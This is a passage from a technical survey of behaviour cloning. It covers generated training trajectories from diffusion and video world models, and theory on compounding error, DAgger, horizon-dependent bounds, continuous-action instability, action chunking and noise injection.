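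*GTA* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) augments data by editing recorded trajectories instead of generating them from pure noise. It adds only part of the noise, which preserves some of the original trajectory, and then removes it while aiming for a multiple of the original return. With a multiplier of 1.3, a trajectory that returned 50 gets a target return of 65. A modest increase is safer than always targeting the maximum, because the model has few or no examples of how to get from a poor trajectory to an excellent one. When the data were already good, light noise worked best and heavier noise made the policy worse.

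Most of their students also used offline reinforcement learning. One method, TD3+BC, includes a cloning term in its objective, and its average score over nine locomotion datasets rose from 76.9 to 84.6. Generating one step at a time made the error in the next state at least five times larger than generating stretches of more than 16 steps. On nine maze tasks, an earlier method that generates single steps lowered another algorithm's average score from 52.0 to 37.0, while GTA raised it to 62.8. *BiTrajDiff* (2025) combines diffusion with stitching by generating a possible past and a possible future for the same state and joining them at that state.

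Lee and colleagues checked their generated data against the simulator's true rewards and next states. These checks can identify bad steps, but they don't measure the return from executing the whole action sequence, so they measure only part of the generation error.

### Video world models

For a robot that sees through cameras, the generated states have to be images. A *video world model* generates video of what might happen next, often from a first frame and a written instruction. Pretraining on internet video exposes a model to far more objects and activities than any robot dataset contains. However, video doesn't include the robot's motor commands, which cloning requires.

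Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, a project led by the chip company NVIDIA, turned such video into training data in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned a video model on recordings of people controlling the robot remotely, so that it learned how this robot looks and moves.
2. They gave the model a photograph of a scene and an instruction, and it generated a video of the robot doing the task.
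3. An inverse dynamics model looked at pairs of frames and estimated the actions between them. By default, its training data were the same robot recordings.
4. They trained a policy to produce the inferred actions from the images and the instruction.

On nine real-world tasks, adding generated trajectories to a small number of real ones, usually 10 to 13 per task, raised average success from 37% to 46.4% on a humanoid, from 23% to 37% on an industrial-style arm and from 21% to 45.5% on a cheap arm. In simulation, a policy trained only on generated trajectories succeeded in 20.6% of attempts across 24 tasks.

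The more surprising results were for behaviour missing from the robot recordings. The humanoid's 2,884 recorded trajectories all showed it picking things up and putting them down. Jang and colleagues generated 50 videos for each of 14 other tasks, such as watering flowers and opening a laptop, and trained a policy on those alone. It scored 43.2%, compared with 11.2% for a policy trained on the original recordings. In rooms that the robot data did not cover, the scores were 28.5% and 0%. Some tasks gave partial credit, for example for lifting a bottle without pouring. The comparison doesn't show how a policy trained on real demonstrations of the same tasks would score.

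The method took 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs to generate 240,000 trajectories for the simulated tasks, or about 20 GPU-minutes per trajectory.

### Inferred actions and invented physics

Errors can enter such data through the actions as well as the video. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the actions separately in *VeriTouch*. They inferred actions from real recordings of five tasks and replayed them on the robot from matching starting positions, with 50 replays per method. The replays succeeded 74% of the time with DreamGen's type of inverse dynamics model and 94% of the time with their own model, which uses finer detail around the gripper. The recordings were real, so generated videos may well give worse results.

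Three other projects try to reduce these errors. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) corrects the inferred wrist positions with a separate reconstruction of the hand. *EVA* (2026) uses the inverse dynamics model to reward the video generator for motions a robot can carry out, and *VAG* (2026) generates video and actions together.

A generated video can teach the wrong action if it gets the object's movement wrong, even when the arm's movement is correct. For example, a cup may rise with the gripper even though the fingers closed beside it. The inverse dynamics model can still recover the arm's motion accurately, and the cloned policy then learns to close its fingers beside the cup. One cause, according to *ProWorld* (2026), is that successful demonstrations contain little evidence of what happens when an action fails.

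Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded-Dreamer*, caught such cases by rebuilding each scene in a physics simulator and replaying the inferred actions there. They kept only the trajectories that completed the task. To measure the effect of this filter, they trained policies on sets in which 100%, 80% or 50% of the trajectories had passed. Over seven real tasks, the better of their two policies averaged 55%, 42% and 24% success, respectively. The sets with more failures also had fewer good examples, so learning bad actions may not explain the whole drop.

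When trained on generated trajectories that had all been verified, the same policy came fairly close to the 64% it reached with 50 human demonstrations per task. When the background and lighting changed, it reached 49%, compared with 16% when trained on the human demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues had deliberately varied the backgrounds and lighting in the generated data, so this advantage came from variation that would have been laborious to record.

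Wang and colleagues filtered their data without a simulator. Their system generates readings from touch sensors in the gripper along with the video. One check rejects a trajectory if the video and touch readings show the gripper in contact with the object at different times. Other checks test for implausible forces or movements. The table gives average success on five real tasks. The last two columns use equal numbers of real and generated trajectories. The first two policies use only cameras, and the others also use touch.

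| Policy | Real data only | Unfiltered data added | Verified data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 6.7% | 9.3% | 18.3% |
| π0.5 | 19.7% | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| N0-VTLA | 31.3% | 33.3% | 51.7% |
| FTP-1 | 20.0% | 27.3% | 35.0% |

Here the filtered and unfiltered sets were the same size, so the difference in results comes from which trajectories they contained. Unfiltered data also did some harm that the averages don't show. In whiteboard wiping, it cut π0.5's score from 21.7% to 1.7%, while verified data raised it to 30%. In a separate test with N0-VTLA, using four verified trajectories for every real one raised average success from 33% to 67%.

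Replaying actions doesn't give a student's exact return, because a student responds to each new image. Its responses can help it, as in MimicGen's gear-assembly task, or lead it into states that the data do not cover. Running the student inside a world model lets it respond to new images, but can bring back the invented physics. According to *ProWorld*, the invented physics can inflate the estimated success rate. *ProWorld* adds simulated failures to the world model's training data to reduce the problem.

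## How small errors compound over an episode

Let ε be the probability that the student's action differs from the teacher's, averaged over the states the teacher visits. Training reduces ε, and held-out trajectories give an estimate of it. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved an upper bound on how much return the student can lose over an episode at a given ε, and this bound grows with the square of the horizon.

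### The quadratic bound

Suppose the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so no episode returns more than H. Start the teacher and the student in the same state and expose them to the same chance events. Their episodes stay identical until the student first picks a different action, so this first disagreement happens in a state that the teacher also reaches, where ε applies. The probability of a disagreement somewhere in the episode is at most the sum of the probabilities at the H steps, which is εH. Afterwards the student may be in states it has never seen, and in the worst case it loses the whole return. So

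$$J(\pi_{\text{teacher}}) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \underbrace{\epsilon H}_{\text{chance of a first error}} \times \underbrace{H}_{\text{most it can cost}} \;=\; \epsilon H^2$$

A mountain road without a barrier comes close to this worst case. Suppose a car errs with probability 0.01 at each step, and its first error takes it off the road for good. It loses one unit of reward at that step and at every later one. The probability that the error has happened by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, so the expected loss is

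$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right] = H - \frac{(1-\epsilon)\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^H\right]}{\epsilon}$$

If the car can instead repair each error at once, an error costs one unit and the expected loss is εH.

| Horizon H | Loss if the first error is permanent | Loss if each error is repaired at once | Bound εH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 | 10,000 |

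While εH is small, the permanent loss is about half the bound, because the error occurs, on average, halfway through the episode. At 1,000 steps, an error is almost certain and the loss approaches its maximum of H. The bound is then ten times that maximum, so it gives no information.

Some errors last until another error cancels them. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. In training, the program receives the correct previous symbol, but in use it receives its own last prediction. If there are two symbols and each determines the next, one error makes all the following symbols wrong until a second error switches them back. With an error rate of ε = 0.01 per symbol, about 29 of 100 symbols are wrong on average.

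### DAgger and recoverability

DAgger supplies the examples of recovery that plain cloning lacks:

1. Train a first student on the teacher's own trajectories.
2. Run the current student, and have the teacher label the states it reaches.
3. Add these to the dataset and train a new student on all of it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the student that performs best in validation.

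In step 2, the teacher can also take over at random points in the episode, less often with each round. This keeps poor early students from filling the dataset with situations that later students will not encounter.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a human teacher on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps because the teacher's laps were so similar. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) reports that the cloned policy failed three or four times per lap. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training, and it did not fall at all after 15.

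In Super Mario Bros., the cloned student often got stuck against obstacles. The planner it imitated always jumped from some distance away, so the planner's trajectories never showed Mario right next to an obstacle. DAgger's students also got stuck there in early rounds, but the planner labelled those states, and the students learned to get free.

How much DAgger can help depends on what a single error costs. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and letting the teacher act from then on. The *recoverability* μ is the most that one wrong action can lose:

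$$\mu = \max_{s,a}\left[\,Q(s,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s)) - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The maximum also runs over the steps of the episode. On the mountain road, μ is H because an error at the first step loses all the reward. μ is 1 if the teacher can repair any error immediately, and 5 if repairing one takes five steps without reward.

Ross and colleagues' bound comes from replacing the teacher with the student one step at a time. Let the student act for the first t steps and the teacher for the rest. Raising t by one changes who acts at a single step, which costs at most μ if the student disagrees with the teacher there and nothing otherwise. After H such changes the student is acting alone, and the total loss is at most

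$$J(\pi_{\text{teacher}}) - J(\pi) \le \mu H \epsilon'$$

Here ε′ is the rate of disagreement in the student's own states. With H = 600, μ = 5 and ε′ = 0.01, the student loses at most 30 of 600 units.

The bound is useful only if ε′ is small, and ε′ can be larger than ε because the student must now act well in awkward states too. Bagnell explains that either one of DAgger's students matches the teacher well in its own rollouts, or the growing dataset becomes too hard for any available student to fit. The proof also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH and a training method with guarantees that neural networks generally lack, although Bagnell reports that DAgger often works without them.

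Labelling every state the student reaches is tiring for a person but easy for a solver. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models.

### When querying the teacher cannot help

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes ε as given. It doesn't show how small ε becomes with N demonstrations, or whether a better method could avoid the quadratic dependence on episode length. Their worst-case example doesn't answer these questions, because plain cloning solves it perfectly after one demonstration.

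*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) constructs a task that is hard for every method. At each step the state is usually a common one, but each of many rare states has a probability of 1/(N + 1). The teacher's action leads to a new state drawn at random, and any other action leads to a dead end without reward. The right action in a state may differ from one step to the next, so the student has to learn each step separately.

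At a given step, each rare state has about a 37% chance of being missing from all N demonstrations, in which case the student has to guess. With 50 rare states, 1,000 demonstrations and two possible actions, it guesses wrong at about 0.9% of steps. In general, the error rate is of order |S|/N, where |S| is the number of states, and the expected loss is of order |S|H²/N until it reaches its maximum. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that when the teacher is deterministic, plain cloning never does worse than this by more than a constant factor. Therefore, no method can improve on plain cloning's worst case by more than a constant factor.

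Letting the student query the teacher during its own episodes doesn't help in this task. The student can ask only about its current state, and if it takes a different action from the teacher, it spends the rest of the episode in the dead end, where the answers are useless. An episode is most informative when the student follows the teacher throughout, but that only gives it another demonstration. DAgger's bound is consistent with this, since μ is close to H.

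A solver avoids this restriction because it can label any state. Knowing the environment's rules also helps. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm for that case, which splits the demonstrations into two halves. It copies the teacher exactly in the states that appear in the first half. For the remaining states, it uses the known rules to choose actions that match how often the teacher reached each state and took each action in the second half. The expected loss is then at most of order |S|H^{3/2}/N, but an exact solution to the matching problem is hard to compute when episodes are long.

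### Why whole trajectories give a better bound

In that hard task, the student has to learn a separate rule for each step, but a neural network normally uses the same parameters throughout the episode. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that when parameters are shared in this way, the horizon matters much less than the quadratic bound suggests.

Their analysis measures error per episode instead of per step. Let ρ be the probability that the student disagrees with the teacher at least once in an episode. The two behave identically until the first disagreement, so ρ is the same whether the teacher or the student is acting, and distribution shift does not affect the calculation. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, the student's expected total reward is at most Rρ below the teacher's.

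It remains to show that n demonstrations make ρ small. Suppose the student chooses from a finite set Π of deterministic policies, one of which is the teacher's. This last condition is called *realisability*. A candidate that disagrees somewhere in a fraction ρ of the teacher's episodes will match all n demonstrations with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ρn). Adding up this probability over all |Π| candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that still matches the data has

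$$\rho \le \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, ρ is at most 0.17%, so the student loses at most 0.17% of R. This bound is the same whether an episode has 10 steps or 1,000.

The older analysis bounds the error rate per step and then multiplies by H, which combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the student disagrees once per episode on average. If it disagrees exactly once in every episode, ρ is 1, but a single demonstration is enough to rule that policy out. If it disagrees at every step of one episode in 100, the policy is much harder to rule out, but ρ is only 0.01.

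The logarithmic loss is useful for real students, which give probabilities to actions. Summed over an episode, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student reproduces all the actions in the demonstration. Minimising it therefore fits the distribution of whole trajectories, and each demonstration counts as one independent example however long it is.

Foster and colleagues measured the fit with the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap. With probability at least 1 − δ, this distance between the teacher's trajectories and the student's is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. If the teacher is deterministic, ρ is at most a constant times this distance, and the result is

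$$J(\pi_{\text{teacher}}) - J(\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The constants are larger than in the simple argument, so the same numbers give a loss of at most 1.4% of R. For a neural network, ln|Π| stands for the network's complexity, because the network is not a finite list of policies. For a simple linear policy with d parameters, d replaces ln|Π|, up to logarithmic factors.

The loss can still depend on the horizon through R or ln|Π|. The table gives the order of the loss for a deterministic teacher, where Π_h is the set of rules available at step h.

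| | Same parameters at every step | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R ln\|Π\| / n | HR ln(max\|Πₕ\|) / n |
| Up to one unit per step (R = H) | H ln\|Π\| / n | H² ln(max\|Πₕ\|) / n |

Rajaraman and colleagues' task belongs in the bottom right cell. Using a separate rule for each step multiplies the complexity by H, because data from one step do not help with any other.

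DAgger's advantage over plain cloning also depends on whether the policy uses separate rules or shared parameters. With separate rules, a version of DAgger replaces the factor R with μ, which is a large gain if errors are easy to repair. With shared parameters and up to one unit of reward per step, DAgger's bound is of order μH ln|Π|/n, which is no better than plain cloning's unless μ is well below 1. Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which μ = 1 and every method, with or without queries, loses at least a constant times H/n.

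They still expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons their bounds don't cover. In one of their examples, the teacher's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but any deviation is easy to correct at the second step. Plain cloning needs enough data to learn the pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction from only a few episodes.

### Random teachers need more data

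If the teacher chooses at random, a disagreement is no longer a sign of error, since two perfect copies of the teacher would also disagree. Foster and colleagues' bound for this case depends on how much the teacher's random choices affect its expected return. Let σ² be the sum over the episode's steps of the average squared difference between the value of the teacher's chosen action and the average value of its choices. Apart from logarithmic factors in n and R, the student's loss is of order

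$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\ln|\Pi|}{n}} + \frac{R\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

With a deterministic teacher, σ² is zero and the loss falls in proportion to 1/n. When σ² is positive, the first term eventually dominates, and cutting the loss to a tenth takes about 100 times as many demonstrations rather than ten times.

Since σ² is never more than R², there is still no separate factor of H. But when each step can earn one unit of reward, R equals H, and the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed loss can grow with H². Foster and colleagues proved that querying the teacher cannot avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case. The growth is linear in H if no single action raises or lowers the expected return by more than a fixed amount.

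When a trained policy generates the data, engineers can often avoid the slower rate by recording the policy's most probable action at each step instead of a random sample. The student then copies this deterministic version of the policy, so the deterministic version's return is the one that matters.

### Experiments with longer episodes

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on the Atari game BeamRider. For teachers, they took policies trained by reinforcement learning and made them deterministic. The students started from random parameters but had the same network architecture as the teachers, which guaranteed realisability. The horizon ranged from 50 to 500 steps, and the rewards were scaled so that the teacher averaged 1 at every horizon.

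For a given number of demonstrations, the loss on Walker2d hardly changed as the horizon grew. On BeamRider it fell slightly, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more states and actions to learn from.

The loss did rise with the horizon H in two other tasks, slightly when a car had to avoid obstacles on a grid and more clearly when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Longer bracket sequences require a more complicated policy, so ln|Π| should grow with H. As a rough check, Foster and colleagues measured the size of the teacher networks' weights, which grew much more for the brackets than for the car. This fits their explanation, but weight size is only an indirect measure of complexity.

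They also followed one training run on Walker2d with each loss. With the logarithmic loss, the error on held-out demonstrations predicted the student's return well. With the squared-error loss, some students had almost the same held-out error but quite different returns.

These experiments support the theory under favourable conditions. A student that is smaller than its teacher, or that sees less, may not satisfy realisability.

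### When the student cannot represent the teacher

Without realisability, more demonstrations no longer reduce ρ to zero. If the best available student errs at 1% of steps, and the errors are spread across episodes, most episodes of a few hundred steps will contain at least one error. In this setting, Foster and colleagues' bound includes a term of order RHε, which becomes the quadratic bound when R = H.

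Minimising the logarithmic loss can also produce a student much worse than the best one available. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that this student's squared Hellinger distance from the teacher can be larger than the best student's by a factor that grows in proportion to H.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give a simple example. A model writes H zeros and ones and has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. In the common situation, the teacher flips a fair coin at each step. In a rare situation, with probability 1/H, it writes only ones. The model's probability of writing a one is

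$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta/\sqrt{H}}}\ \text{(common)}, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}\ \text{(rare)}$$

With θ = 0, the model is perfect in the common situation and fails in the rare one. With θ = 1, its probability of a one in the rare situation rises from 0.5 to 0.73. It still has almost no chance of writing a long row of ones, but the reduction in logarithmic loss adds up over H steps and outweighs the increase in the common situation. Minimising this loss therefore gives θ = 1, even with unlimited data. For H = 10,000, the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.06 with θ = 1 and at most 0.0002 with θ = 0. Distribution shift does not cause this error, because the model's probabilities do not depend on what it has already written.

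Rohatgi and colleagues showed that a different estimator can keep the factor constant but requires impractical optimisation. They also proved that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step can have a factor of order H. For simple linear models that output zeros and ones, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found an efficient method with a factor of at most order √H. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method that returns a single model of this kind can do better for models of every size.

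*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) points out that the size of the problem depends on how error is measured. The logarithmic loss directly minimises the KL divergence between whole trajectories. By that measure θ = 1 is the best choice, because KL divergence heavily penalises the near-impossible row of ones. Whether it is the better policy depends on how much reward depends on the rare situation, which the demonstrations do not show. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, argue that a student that has to make some mistakes needs to interact with the environment to find out which ones reduce reward the most.

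### What "quadratic" means

The quadratic bound describes how much return a student could lose as episodes get longer if the error rate per step stays fixed. Foster and colleagues' bound is compatible with this because it holds the number of demonstrations fixed instead, and longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from. A student trained on short episodes and then run for longer ones gets no such extra data, so the quadratic bound is more relevant in that case.

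The quadratic loss, εH², is also a loss in total reward. If each step earns up to one unit, the maximum return grows linearly with H, so the loss is a share εH of that maximum. On the mountain road, the student loses about 5% of the return over 10 steps and 37% over 100. Foster and colleagues' scaled rewards also express loss as a share, so their flat result on Walker2d means that the total unscaled loss grows roughly in proportion to the length of the walk.

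H also doesn't have to be the full length of the episode. Bagnell recommends treating it as an effective horizon, which depends on how long the effects of a mistake last. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If it errs at one step in 1,000 and each error reduces the reward by at most five seconds' worth, it loses at most about 1,800 units, or 5%. The quadratic bound for the loss would be nearly 1.3 million.

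Discounting has a similar effect. It weights a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less, and the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proves a bound that grows with the square of this horizon and gives an example in which the growth is actually quadratic.

The quadratic bound applies when ε is the probability of choosing a different action from the teacher's. A cloned policy's steering angle almost never matches the teacher's exactly, so for continuous actions engineers measure the size of the difference instead. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the horizon.

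## Compounding error with continuous actions and methods that limit it

A cloned steering angle is almost always slightly wrong, but this does no harm if the effects of a slight error fade. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the vehicle or robot settles by itself after a disturbance and the teacher also controls it stably.

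### Exponential growth in a stable system

Their definition of stability is strict. Suppose the same system runs twice, from states s₁ and s₁′, with actions a and a′. It is *exponentially stable* if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that the gap between the runs always satisfies

$$\lVert s_{t+1}-s'_{t+1}\rVert \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\lVert s_1-s'_1\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\lVert a_k-a'_k\rVert$$

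The effect of any disturbance therefore decays exponentially. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a displacement of one centimetre shrinks to about a third of a centimetre in ten steps. The theorem assumes that the system is stable in this way both without control and under the teacher's control.

The teacher is deterministic, and its action changes smoothly with the state. The student learns from n of the teacher's trajectories without knowing the dynamics. The student must also be a simple policy, meaning that its average action changes smoothly with the state and any noise around that average has the same distribution in every state. Examples include a smooth network that outputs one action and a Gaussian policy with fixed variance.

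Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which supervised learning can bring the action error on the teacher's states down to a small ε. Yet for any method that produces simple policies, there is a task in the family on which the student's expected return falls short of the teacher's by at least

$$c\,\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon,\;\frac{1}{ML^{2}}\right\}$$

Here c is a constant, L limits how fast the student's average action changes with the state, and M limits how sharply that rate can vary. 1.05^H is about 131 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200 steps, though the second term caps the guaranteed loss. The bound depends on the form of the policy, not on the training method, so offline reinforcement learning doesn't avoid it, even if the rewards are known.

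### Two systems that produce the same data

The proof uses a pair of systems that the teacher's data cannot distinguish. With one choice of numbers, the state is (x, y), the action is (u, v), and the next state is

$$\text{System 1:}\quad x' = 1.5x+0.75y+u,\qquad y'=-0.75x+v$$
$$\text{System 2:}\quad x' = -0.875x+0.75y+u,\qquad y'=v$$

Without any control, both systems return to (0, 0). In system 1, x alone would grow by half at each step, but a positive x makes y negative, which pulls x back toward 0.

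Each system has its own teacher, which brings it to (0, 0) in one step. The first teacher uses u = −1.5x − 0.75y and v = 0.75x. The second uses u = 0.875x − 0.75y and v = 0. If x is zero in all the demonstrations, both teachers choose u = −0.75y and v = 0, and both systems move to (0, 0), so the data are identical.

A student that copies these data learns u = −0.75y + kx, where the demonstrations contain no information about k. Its term −0.75y cancels the pull that kept system 1 stable. Each step then multiplies x by 1.5 + k in system 1 and by k − 0.875 in system 2. If the student matches the first teacher, with k = −1.5, it is perfect in system 1, but in system 2 the size of x more than doubles at every step. If it matches the second teacher, x grows just as fast in system 1. The two factors always differ by 2.375, so even the best choice of k enlarges x by a factor of 1.1875 per step in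 both systems. After 40 steps, an error of 0.001 has grown to nearly 1.

The first error in x comes from another part of the task. Half of the episodes in the full construction start in a region where the teacher's action follows a complicated curve, which the student can learn only approximately. The student therefore leaves this region with x slightly off zero, where the teacher would have x exactly zero. More demonstrations shrink this error but never show how to correct it.

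The same argument applies to smooth nonlinear students, because they are nearly linear close to zero. It would fail if the training algorithm had access to the dynamics, because training could then exclude every policy that destabilises the system, although the search might be slow. Engineers often know the dynamics when they generate data in a simulator, but usually not when they work from logged data.

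In simulations of such a task, the plain clone's rollouts got worse during training even as its validation loss fell. Random actions kept x closer to zero than any trained policy did, because the system damped the random actions' effects.

### Why the horizon-free bound does not apply

Foster and colleagues' bound for the logarithmic loss does not grow this way, but it depends on the probability that the student disagrees with the teacher at least once in an episode. With continuous actions, that probability is normally 1. Even a student whose steering is always within a thousandth of a degree of the teacher's disagrees in every episode, so the bound does not rule out losing the whole return.

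More data do not ensure that a student can match a continuous action exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a teacher whose action depends on a single number between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than that number. From n exact examples, a student can learn the action to within about 1/n on average, but in the worst case its probability of matching the action exactly is zero. Having the student draw its action from a bell curve doesn't solve the problem, because the total variation distance between a single fixed action and any bell curve is 1, the maximum, however narrow the curve.

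Rounding the actions, for example to the nearest degree, lets the student match them exactly, but the rounding errors can themselves grow exponentially. Language models avoid this problem because their actions are discrete pieces of text.

### Policies and data that avoid the growth

Each restriction on the student matters, as a system with only one number in its state shows. Let x′ = 1.2x + u or x′ = −1.2x + u, where the student doesn't know the sign. If it uses u = kx, the size of x grows by a factor of at least 1.2 per step in one of the two cases. Policies that are not simple can do better:

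- A policy that keeps track of time can alternate between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x. One of the two brings x to exactly zero, and x then stays there. A policy with a longer memory can work out the sign from one transition.
- A policy can choose between the same two actions at random. It fails ten times in a row with a probability of less than 1 in 1,000. This randomness depends on the state, unlike that of a fixed-width bell curve.
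- A policy that is not smooth can divide the distances from zero into bands and switch between the two actions from band to band. A wrong choice soon pushes x into a band where the choice is right.

These policies are illustrations, each designed for one known ambiguity. For a broader class of random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues proved a weaker lower bound, in which large errors occur only rarely.

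Better data can also limit the growth. If the teacher's states at each step after the first are spread smoothly in every direction, the demonstrations include states with x slightly off zero and show which correction works there. The loss of plain cloning then grows only polynomially with the horizon. This result requires a smooth student and a teacher that stabilises the system, but the system does not have to be stable on its own.

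Without such data, the lower bound for an unstable system grows as 2^H, so an error of one in a million can grow to about 1 within 20 steps. The bound applies to every policy, including random ones and ones with memory. The proof requires the number of state dimensions to grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of H. A policy can try both options when only one sign is unknown, but with many dimensions there are too many possibilities to try before the error becomes large.

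### Action chunks

Many robot policies predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out several of them before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that these action chunks can stop the error from growing exponentially if the system is stable on its own. In the two-system example, the student's reactions to x caused the instability. During a chunk the student does not react, so the system has time to damp the error.

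The chunk has to be long enough for this damping to outweigh whatever the student adds when it plans again. The condition has the form

$$\ell > \frac{\ln K}{\ln(1/\rho)}$$

where ℓ is the number of actions carried out per chunk. K depends on C and on how strongly the policy reacts to the state, and roughly measures how much replanning can enlarge an error. With ρ = 0.9 and K = 5, 16 actions are enough. If K is ten times larger, the chunk needs 38. Under this condition, the student's total squared deviation from the teacher's path is at most a constant times its squared action error on the teacher's states, and the constant does not depend on the horizon.

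The proof also assumes that each chunk would be stable in some hypothetical system. That system need not resemble the real one, but ordinary training does not guarantee that such a system exists.

Robot arms often meet the main condition because the policy outputs a target position for the gripper and a fast low-level controller moves the gripper there. Two arms that start a centimetre apart and receive the same targets end up in nearly the same place. In contrast, if a car replays steering angles without feedback, any error in its heading persists and carries it out of the lane.

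Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on Tool Hang, a precise assembly task from robomimic. They trained students on 100 trajectories from a deterministic policy that saw the full state, so neither human habits nor missing information could explain a benefit from chunks. Executing a few actions from each chunk raised the success rate sharply. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action did not bring the same gain. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without control, chunks made performance much worse.

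### Noise while the teacher acts

For unstable systems, the data have to change. Zhang and colleagues studied a simple way of doing this, which is to disturb the teacher while it acts:

$$\tilde a_t=\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\tilde s_t),\qquad \tilde s_{t+1}=f(\tilde s_t,\;\tilde a_t+\sigma z_t)$$

The function f gives the next state, z is random noise and σ sets the noise's strength. The system carries out the noisy action, but the dataset records the clean action, which is the teacher's action before noise is added. Suppose noise turns the wheels to the right and the car drifts towards the line. The next recorded action is the teacher's correction to the left, and the unwanted turn never becomes a training target. This avoids the problem that kept Pomerleau from having his driver swerve. Clean actions are easy to record when the teacher is a program that computes them before the noise is added.

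Adding noise to the controls works because the student's errors also enter through the controls, so both push the system in the same directions. The noise also spreads the states most in the directions where disturbances grow fastest, which is where examples help the student most. The noise therefore doesn't have to cover every direction.

Half of the trajectories in the analysis have no noise. A student trained only on noisy trajectories may learn the teacher's behaviour around the disturbed path but miss details of the normal one, which can leave an error that remains however many trajectories there are. With the mixture, the student's total squared deviation is at most of order H/σ² times its squared action error on the training distribution. Stronger noise (larger σ) therefore improves the bound, up to a limit set by how smooth the teacher and the dynamics are.

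On HalfCheetah, students trained with clean labels improved even when the noise changed each motor command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Students trained on the noisy actions failed badly. The exact share of undisturbed runs mattered little once there were enough disturbed ones. Adding noise gave results comparable to DAgger's without student rollouts, and it was more reliable on a simulated humanoid.

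The teacher must be able to recover from the disturbances, and the theory requires smooth behaviour. Contact between hard objects can violate the smoothness requirement, and so can a planner that switches abruptly between solutions. Equal noise in every control may also be unsuitable for delicate work with a robot hand. A failed recovery wastes only computing time in a simulator but can cause an accident on a road or near people.

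### Why chunks help with human demonstrations

The theory shows that chunks can reduce compounding error, but they may also help real robots for other reasons. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunks with *delayed policies*, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. If chunks work because the student makes fewer decisions, a delayed policy should not perform as well.

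Delayed policies did better than chunked policies on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, but worse on the harder robomimic tasks. The table gives success rates at the best chunk length or delay for each method. In the random-delay column, the policy picks a new delay at every step.

| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Several chunk policies combined |
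|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 88.3% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 41.5% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% | 87.6% |

Old observations help partly because people do not act on the current scene alone. On LIBERO-90, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current one. When people opened a drawer, for example, they paused at the handle before pulling. The current image doesn't show how long the arm has been waiting, so a policy given only that image learns a mixture of waiting and pulling. An older image that still shows the arm on its way to the handle helps the policy time the pull.

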